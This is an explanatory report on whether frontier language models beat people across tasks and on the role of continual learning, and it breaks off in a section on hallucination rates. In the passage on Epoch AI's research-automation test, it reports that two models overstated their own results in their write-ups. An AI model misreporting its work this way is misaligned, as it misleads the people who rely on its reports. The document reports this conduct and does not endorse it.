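# Whether frontier language models are superhuman across tasks, and what continual learning has to do with it

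## What is claimed, and what continual learning means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose ones at a given date frontier models, and people now use them to write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. The best of them outscore specialists on many tests. But developers normally stop changing a model once they release it, so the model doesn't, on its own, carry anything over from one job to the next. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an ordinary case in customer service, where an agent (a model that can act through software) settles a difficult request today and "will start from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow".

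In people, doing well on a test and learning well on the job tend to go together, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt remarked in a reply to an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). Language models can do well on tests without learning well on the job, so one person can call frontier models superhuman while another, looking at the same models, doubts that they could hold down an office job.

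### Better than whom, and at which tasks

Much of the careful thinking about "superhuman" comes from attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position*, which sorts AI systems into levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI. One of the best known describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The researchers objected that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

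Their scale compares systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of that group, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For English writing, the group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Restricting the comparison to skilled adults makes a large difference in programming, because most adults cannot program and the median adult is therefore much easier to beat than the median programmer.

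Other researchers use different bars. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare a system with one well-educated adult and expressly exclude the pooled knowledge of all such adults. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median human for AGI and expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. For superintelligence, they require a system to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything. They illustrate this with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. They fix the year because better tools would otherwise keep raising the human bar.

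"Across tasks" is just as loose. It can mean on average over a set of tasks, on most of them, or on every one. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten equally weighted abilities, so a system with no ability in one of them could still reach 90 out of 100. Morris and colleagues instead require a minimum level on most tasks. They decline to name a percentage, but expect it to be very high and still short of 100, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized that scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five grades of breadth.

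An invented example shows how much these versions differ. Scores are out of 100, and the returns-desk row gives each person's score in their tenth week at the same shop.

| Task | Model | Median adult | Typical expert | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering written medical questions | 96 | 35 | 80 | 93 |
| Finding faults in short programs | 90 | 10 | 70 | 97 |
| Running a shop's returns desk | 45 | 60 | 75 | 92 |
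| Average | 77 | 35 | 75 | 94 |

This model beats both the median adult and the typical expert on average and on two of the three tasks, but not on every task. It loses to the best person on average and on most tasks, but still beats the best person alive at medical questions. So "better than experts across tasks" is true of this model if it means on average or on most tasks, and false if it means on every task. People can defend either side with accurate numbers. The average is also fragile. If the model scored 38 instead of 45 at the returns desk, its average would fall just below the expert's, although it would still win the same two tasks. "Best person" also refers to more than one person, because the best diagnostician and the best programmer are almost certainly different people.

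If the task set had another written exam in place of the returns desk, the model might well beat the typical expert at everything in it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the main weakness of defining AGI by superior performance is that a result is only as general as the task set, which the party making the claim chooses. That applies to the claims companies make when they launch a model, though it does not make the underlying results false. The same paper gives the best defense of such claims, which is practical. If a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, asking for further proof of generality can seem more metaphysical than useful.

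### What stays fixed and what changes

A person's score at the returns desk, unlike a score on the exams, depends on ten weeks of practice at that particular shop. A model may not gain from those weeks, depending on which parts of it can change.

A model consists mainly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the output is useful. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, notes that praising a model in a chat does not change its weights. Fixed weights offer some protection, since users could otherwise gradually train a model to behave badly.

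The text in front of the model does change. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, or word pieces. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could learn a task from instructions and a few examples in its context window, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model shown three invoices sorted by an unfamiliar rule may sort the fourth correctly.

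*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the process as two loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks. In the inner loop, which runs while someone is using the model, the examples change its internal representations of the task but not the weights. Training has already given the fixed model a general ability to learn from text.

That kind of learning lasts only as long as the text does. Patel sometimes wrote essays with a model, passage by passage. Its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, it began to make good ones. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his taste.

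Whether anything survives the end of a session depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the harness, which runs the model, from the scaffolding of instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that many people use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. This report uses the broad sense. A harness can keep notes that the model writes for its own later use and put them back into the context window when they become relevant. When a history grows too long, the harness can replace it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Without such help, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put it in a passage that VentureBeat quoted.

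An agent's score therefore measures the model and its harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. If an agent improves from one week to the next, the improvement may come entirely from its notes.

### What counts as continual learning

Suppose the model in the table scores 45 at the returns desk every week for ten weeks. A new employee starts at 30 and gains five points a week, catching up with the model in the fourth week and reaching 75 in the tenth. Which of them scores higher therefore depends on the week of the test. In a theoretical discussion of how to compare learning systems, Genewein and colleagues propose using the average score over a whole lifetime. By that measure, the employee does better over the ten weeks, averaging 52.5 to the model's 45.

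What the employee has is continual learning: improvement through a sequence of experiences that keeps what came before, by whatever mechanism. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability in agents, expresses it as an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for whatever the system retains outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The letter e stands for the experience available at step n, including any feedback. The rule U takes all of this and returns new weights and a new outside state. If the weights stay fixed, it reduces to

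Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and everything the system learns has to go into s.

Some people would not call it learning when a model consults stored text without changing its weights. According to Transformer, learning is at its core the updating of weights, and a model that relies on stored text is like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison is a good one, but defining learning this way would rule out learning from notes before anyone ran an experiment. Morris and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and the same reasoning applies to learning. If changing the weights achieves something that notes cannot, the difference should be visible in how well the model performs tasks.

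The definition also sets no minimum learning speed, so a system that needs a thousand repetitions where a person needs five still satisfies it. Greenblatt thought the gap between models and people in 2025 was largely this kind of difference in degree. Models gained less from each experience and were worse at judging whether their own work had gone well.

Three different abilities tend to travel under the name of memory or learning, and a test of one says little about the others.

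**Recalling a fact.** In week one the manager extends the returns period to 45 days, and in week three the agent can still state the new period. Tablan and colleagues observe that tests of memory software focus on this ability to recover a detail from earlier in a long interaction. Hendrycks and colleagues use a broader notion. They separate storing new memories from retrieving existing knowledge, and they include procedures and a user's corrections under storage, as well as facts and stories.

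**Getting better at a task** means, for example, that the agent handles more returns correctly in week three because of what happened in weeks one and two. Recall does not guarantee this, because an agent can have the 45-day rule in its notes and never look it up, or apply it to a sale that the rule doesn't cover. The natural measure is the learning gain, which is the system's score with earlier experience minus its score without it. Calculating it requires a stateful run, in which the agent keeps its earlier experience, and a stateless run, in which it starts each task afresh. Most standard tests are stateless, and Tablan and colleagues point out that this makes learning between attempts impossible. In a stateful run, the agent may still have last week's files and open tickets, which let it carry on with the work, but *Continual Learning Exam* cautions that this continuity does not establish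 that the agent has become more capable.

**Keeping old skills while gaining new ones.** After the agent has learned the holiday rules, it still handles an ordinary return properly. Neural network researchers have worried about this since 1989 because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network's weights are trained on something new. Keeping the weights fixed avoids that problem, but notes can fail in other ways. A new note can contradict an old one, and compaction can drop the reason for a rule or the rule and its reason together. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming agent, would often undo a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary had left out why he and the agent had made it. Tablan and colleagues measure retention with a "hold rate", the probability that an agent that passed a task on one attempt passes it again on the next.

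### Why fixed weights allow some of it

If the agent refuses a refund and the manager later allows it, the harness gives the model the outcome after the conversation ends. The model then writes a short rule, such as "when a customer has a loyalty card, accept the return without a receipt", and the harness saves it. When a similar customer arrives the next day, the agent searches its saved rules, retrieves this one into its context window, and applies it through in-context learning. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that develops memory software, built their agent on this pattern. The agent's weights never change, but the system as a whole can use information it did not have the day before.

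The model has to notice something worth keeping, put it into words, find those words again at the right moment and act on them, and it can fail at any of these steps. Patel has the most doubts about putting the lesson into words. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However good the instructions become, nobody learns the saxophone that way. The argument depends on how much of a skill is hard to write down. Nearly all of playing a wind instrument is, but this is less clear for office work, much of which already consists of text. Patel himself allowed that summaries might work better in software engineering than elsewhere.

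He was also writing in June 2025. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. The unqualified claim that language models cannot learn from practice is therefore out of date, but how much they learn, and at what kinds of work, is still open.

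A poor result on a long job doesn't settle it either, because the agent may simply have planned badly. Greenblatt guessed that for most useful tasks something other than learning on the job was holding models back. To separate these possibilities, the evidence has to answer several questions:

- Whom did the researchers compare the model with, and what tools and how much time did those people have?
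- Does the model lead on most tasks, on every task, or only on the average?
- Does an agent that keeps its earlier experience do better than the same agent without it, and does it hold on to what it could already do?
- How does that gain compare with what a person gets from the same practice?
- Does further training of the weights add anything that better notes and a longer context window do not?
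- Are any of the remaining gaps fundamental, in the sense that no increase in scale, context or quality of notes would close them while the weights stay fixed?

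## How a model is compared with people

Any claim that a model beats doctors or programmers compares two scores, and both depend on many choices by researchers. The choices behind the human score get less attention. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of tests in which a system answers questions about images, includes an audit of 101 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only 49 report a human baseline, the measured performance of some group of people. Of those 49, one states a time limit and another states the screen resolution. So when a model outscores people on a test of this kind, a reader usually can't tell how long the people had to look at each image.

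### The people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, is a good guide to what readers need to know. It asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any difference between the human test and the model's test, and justify the human figure if it is neither a mean nor the same statistic they give for the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences.

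Medical studies show how much the number of people tested matters. In *AgentClinic*, which tests diagnosis through dialogue, three physicians scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that comparison, scored 62.1%, plus or minus 3.3 points. The physicians' range is so wide that doctors in general could be well ahead of the model or far behind it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, but comparing a newer model with so few physicians could have the same problem.

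The choice of people can matter as much. In spring 2026, a study in *Science* gave OpenAI's o1 model information from the charts of real emergency patients. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the model named the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects to headlines that AI had beaten emergency doctors, on the grounds that the human figures came from two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor, and that listing likely diagnoses is not really what emergency doctors do.

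A larger group helps only if its members are similar enough for their average to be meaningful. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares a system called MIRA with ten physicians. Four are board-certified and have 7 to 11 years of practice. The other six range from a newly licensed doctor to a blood and cancer specialist with 15 years of experience, and include a radiologist, so a single average over those six would be hard to interpret. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* instead separates 27 mid-career orthopedic physicians from 15 senior ones and gives both groups the same 40 cases. The physicians then repeat the cases with a model's suggestions. This also compares doctors working alone with doctors using a model, which is closer to how a hospital would use a model.

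Even with a well-chosen group, whether the model beats people can depend on which summary statistic is used. Suppose five doctors score 30, 40, 45, 60 and 90. Their median is 45 and their mean is 53, so a model that scores 50 is above the median but below the mean. The best score, 90, is an unstable target because it tends to rise as researchers recruit more people.

Working conditions also affect the comparison. People paid a flat fee per question have a reason to hurry, unless they also get a bonus for correct answers. Doctors tested without reference books lack help they would have at work. Differences in practice are easy to overlook. A developer may spend weeks adjusting a model's harness to a test that the human participants first see on the day they take it. The amount of practice each side gets is central to the comparison in unfamiliar games such as ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers.

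### The model

A person normally takes a test once, but a model can take it ten times, at several settings for how long it reasons before answering, and its developer chooses which results to report. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The choice of harness can matter even more. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the test makers' harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

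Developers can also score several models as if they were one. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, argue that ordinary benchmark results understate what existing models can do, because different models get different questions right. They imagine an oracle, a perfect selector that sends each question to whichever model is most likely to answer it correctly. Its score is

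O = (1/N) Σₙ maxₗ μₙₗ

where N is the number of questions and μₙₗ is the probability that model l answers question n correctly. Suppose model A has a 0.9 chance on the first question and 0.3 on the second, while model B has 0.4 and 0.8. Either model alone averages 0.6. The oracle sends the first question to A and the second to B, and averages 0.85.

The second step is to let every model answer k times and have a perfect judge pick out a correct answer if there is one. The chance of success on question n is then

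1 − Πₗ (1 − μₙₗ)ᵏ

With one try per model, the pair in the example reaches 0.90. With ten tries each, it almost never fails.

Fowler and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest from late 2025, on 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Choosing the best model for each question raised this to 88.8%, and ten tries per model with the perfect judge raised it to 95.2%. The paper's main figures are error reductions of 54% and 82%. These average the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so a benchmark where the best model made few mistakes counts as much as one where it made many. Comparing the average error before and after gives reductions of about 36% and 73%.

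The perfect judge is also assumed to be free, although no real judge is. Even without the cost of judging, the average cost rises from about $0.17 to $9.34, a factor of 55. On multiple-choice questions, high scores come mostly from the judge. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, normally offers four options, so someone guessing blindly would get 25% with one try but 94% with ten tries and a judge that always recognizes the right answer. The models' score of 100% under these rules is therefore weak evidence of what they know. The score from repeated tries is much more meaningful where a cheap and reliable check exists, as it does for some programs and proofs.

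*The Capability Frontier* also describes a statistical trap in picking winners. Researchers estimate each model's ability from a limited number of answers, and the model that looks best on a question is often one that got lucky. When L equally good models each answer G times, the overestimate is roughly

σ √(2 ln L / G)

where σ is the spread of a single answer's score. For 21 models and ten answers it comes to about 0.78σ. Fowler and colleagues correct for this. The same trap applies to people: the top scorer among ten doctors is partly the best doctor and partly the luckiest. And if a developer may pool 21 models, a fair opponent might be a pool of doctors with the same perfect judge, who would also score higher than any one of them.

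A model's reported scores can change even when the model stays the same. OpenAI revised several figures on its launch page for Astra within hours of publishing it, and Forlini tracked the changes through archived copies.

| Figure on the launch page | First version, September 3 | Later that day | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, rate of false statements | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of false statements | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
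| Claude Fable 5.1, hard mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, but its reported lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 10, 20 or 15 points depending on when someone looked. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Some changes favored Anthropic, whose models gained one or two points on a health benchmark. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized OpenAI's technical report for not giving the number of questions in the test of false statements. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. These problems cast little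 doubt on a 40-point lead, but a three-point lead on launch day could disappear within a week.

### What to measure

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the most common measure and the easiest to check. It can only be used on tasks with a known answer, and it usually counts all mistakes equally, so missing a cancer lowers the score as much as missing a sprain.

A report or a design has no single right answer. For work like this, researchers can show experts two versions without revealing who made them, and ask which is better. They can turn many such choices into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players, in which the expected share of wins for A over B is

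1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons. But judges can prefer one version even when neither is good enough to use, and they may reward polish while missing an error that would surface a month later.

Another approach is to time skilled people on each task and see how a model's success falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

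p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With h at four hours and β at 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. People often quote h alone, though few employers would accept a coin toss. The figure also depends on whom the researchers timed. A contractor who is new to a program needs longer to fix it than the person who wrote it, so timing the contractor makes the same achievement by the model look bigger.

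Buyers care about the cost per finished task, including the cost of failed attempts. That figure leaves out the time people spend checking the work unless researchers add it.

None of these measures shows how much experience a system needed to reach its score, which is the quantity that matters most for continual learning. Researchers can count examples, attempts or weeks on the job, but it is harder to decide where to start counting. A new nurse has lived for more than twenty years before the first shift, and a model has already been trained on more text than anyone could read. Learning speed also doesn't show what level a learner will reach, since a fast learner may stop improving early.

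### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) was published in *Science* in October 2026 and involves most of these choices. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system scored 80.3% on 325 more typical cases from emergency admissions, compared with 46.8% for physicians.

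Each case begins with a short description of the patient. The person or model being tested then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. One language model answers these requests from the patient's record, and another grades the final diagnosis. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the answering model also invented plausible results for tests missing from the record, because "not available" would have hinted that the test would not help. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

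MAI-DxO is a harness in which a single model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach surgery and low-fruit diet, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

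Still, the harness doesn't account for most of the lead over doctors. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with a bare prompt, at an average of $7,850 in simulated medical costs per case. With the harness, it scored 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184 when several panels worked in parallel. The physicians scored 20% at $2,963. For o3, the strongest model, the harness mostly reduced costs. Across models from several developers, the harness raised scores by an average of 11 percentage points.

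The 2025 version involved 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They had no time limit and used the same text interface as the models, but the researchers barred them from using search engines and language models, partly because the published cases are online. That rule left the result open to criticism, since doctors look things up in practice. The *Science* version includes physicians who could do so. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web search. Access to references therefore cut the system's advantage from nearly four times the doctors' accuracy to a little over twice.

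The more serious objection, which 박 relays from the news site TechCrunch, is that in a real hospital specialists or a team, rather than a single generalist, would handle cases this hard. The emergency cases are a fairer test for a generalist, and on those the gap shrinks from 47 points to about 34, which is still very large.

The simulation also leaves out much of medicine. The doctor can't see the patient or call a colleague. Each case has a documented diagnosis to find, and the emergency set includes only admitted patients, so it can't be used to measure how often the system would alarm people who could safely have gone home. Some models may also have memorized cases. In 2025 the researchers set aside the 56 most recent journal cases because many had appeared after the models' training data ended, but a newer model may have read them. The study is strong evidence that the system diagnoses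 such cases better than a generalist working alone through a text window. It doesn't compare the system with a specialist team, and Microsoft has only now begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Whether a score predicts the job

Greenblatt remarks that test results and learning on the job tend to go together in people. This is probably because a person who can answer hard questions about kidney failure has usually spent years around patients, and can probably also notice a missing lab report and remember what happened last Tuesday. A model may have reached the same score by training on enormous amounts of text, so its score is much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

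Researchers can give models samples of the work itself, or check whether models that do well on exams also do well on work samples, so nobody has to assume that exam results carry over to work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tries the second approach. It starts with 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and examines whether academic and economic benchmarks measure the same thing. The economic ones include GDPval, a set of tasks from paid occupations. The paper's structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about the economic benchmarks. Only 96 of the configurations had been run on those benchmarks, so it remains unsettled whether models that do well on exams also do well on work samples.

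Even if models' exam scores correlated perfectly with their job performance, equal exam scores wouldn't show that a model and a person would do the job equally well. If every model's job score were its exam score minus 40, and every person's were their exam score minus 5, exams would rank the models perfectly, but a model and a person who both got 90 on the exam would get 50 and 85 on the job. Work samples avoid this problem if people do the same work under the same conditions and the samples last long enough for learning on the job to make a difference. An employee's ten weeks of experience has little chance to help on a task that takes an afternoon and comes with complete instructions.

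### Whether people are the right measure

All of these comparisons use people as the standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is a mistake, because human generality is an illusion. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and people call these abilities general because they can't perceive what lies outside them. Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is weak compared with an ordinary chess program, and seems good only because other people are worse.

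Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

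They are right about that, but their conclusion is less secure. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best on every possible problem. Most possible problems have no structure and interest nobody, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system that is excellent at nearly everything people want done. And a shop hiring for its returns desk can sensibly ask whether a model would do better than the person it would otherwise hire, even if that person's intelligence doesn't count as general.

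Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal for what to measure is more useful here. They would judge a system by how quickly it acquires new skills, including ones that people can't acquire, rather than by a checklist of skills. By that standard, a model that scores very well but improves little with practice has a serious weakness, which a table of accuracies wouldn't show. But the new skills have to be worth having, and the proposal leaves open how to decide which ones are.

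## Results across many kinds of task

OpenAI has come closest to saying that its models now outperform people at work in general. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the phrase in the article's title. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

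In their written claims, the companies mostly compare their models with other models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two, which are versions of one model with stronger and weaker safeguards, as "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 17, 2026) calls Astra "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists.

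The score tables behind these claims include almost no human scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results on 14 tests but no human scores. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra compares the model's scores with people's only on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ranking among models is also less clear than the slogans suggest. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while three Anthropic models scored between 62.1 and 65.7.

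### Mathematics

A model that solves an open problem has done something no person had done, in some cases after more than a century of trying. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model had not been trained specifically for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results in fields from group theory to cryptography.

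In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move and is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the company wrote out its full results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The work took about a week, roughly 10,000 agents and "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from them. If so, the result is better evidence that the agents can complete a proof quickly than that they can find a promising approach.

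A month later OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly one problem in eleven. The average effort for most results was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A mathematician who made progress on open problems at that rate and speed would be the most productive in history.

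Two further results were deeper. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company put the proof into Lean the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. People had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers on a single line, which gives the best possible bounds on the number of primes below a given size. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited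 Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

The best systems are superhuman at proving conjectures that somebody has already stated, even by the strict standard of beating everyone, although a person and a model produced the Riemann proof together. Mathematicians also decide which questions deserve attention and explain answers to each other. The quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen found in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of OpenAI's papers dwelt on routine setup and introduced the crucial idea deep in the text without highlighting it. There was a Lean proof, but he gained no understanding from it. Alpöge's proof came as about 17 million lines of code with no paper. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October release "the beginning,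 not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

Mathematics is also a field where an agent loses little by starting each problem afresh. The problem has an exact statement, the relevant literature was largely available during training, and a computer can check the answer. The agent has no customers to get to know and no unwritten office rules to pick up. It needs to remember what it learns from a failed attempt only until the proof is finished. These results therefore show how far a system can get with fixed weights, but they are little guide to its performance in jobs that depend mostly on knowledge specific to one workplace.

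### Choosing experiments, judging proposals and inventing methods

AI research is a less tidy field, and models do better than people at some parts of it and worse at others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, to separate judgment from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. If the best expert attempt needed 100 hours of computing to reach a given result, the model would need about 43.

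The best human attempt on each task is a demanding standard, because a different expert can set it each time. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so on that trend the models drew level with the best expert only three or four months earlier. Choosing a good next experiment depends on learning from the previous ones, which Opus 5.5 could evidently do with fixed weights, at least within a single task.

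Models did much worse at judging other people's ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, they scored near chance, except for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below it.

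Missing experience could explain this. Senior researchers have watched many proposals fail, including their own, while a model has only read about the outcomes that someone wrote up. But there are at least two other explanations. Developers can train a model against an experiment's measured result much more easily than against a judgment about whether a project is worthwhile, which would also explain the contrast with *TasteVal*. And the expert opinions used to score the model may reflect the fashions of the field as well as the merits of the proposals. To investigate, researchers could show a model half of the labeled pairs, with the experts' reasons, and test it on the other half. If its agreement with the experts rose from 60% to 75%, the model had mostly lacked experience that a few pages of text can supply. If it stayed at 60%, then either the experts' taste is hard to convey in writing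 or the model lacks some other ability.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI challenged models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method cut an error rate from 40% to 30%, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would cut it to 38.5% and Fable 5's to 39.8%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

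Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Inventing the method was therefore only part of the difficulty. The rest must lie in carrying it out or in recognizing when it has not worked. An agent that exaggerates its own findings will draw the wrong lessons from them, even if it can store those lessons in its weights, so continual learning might make it worse. These results are in some tension with *TasteVal*, but the two studies used different models, and choosing efficiently among experiments is a narrower task than finding an idea that took the whole field's efforts to find.

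### Knowing when not to answer

Models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on a broad range of topics, and the firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (all questions that the model did not answer correctly)

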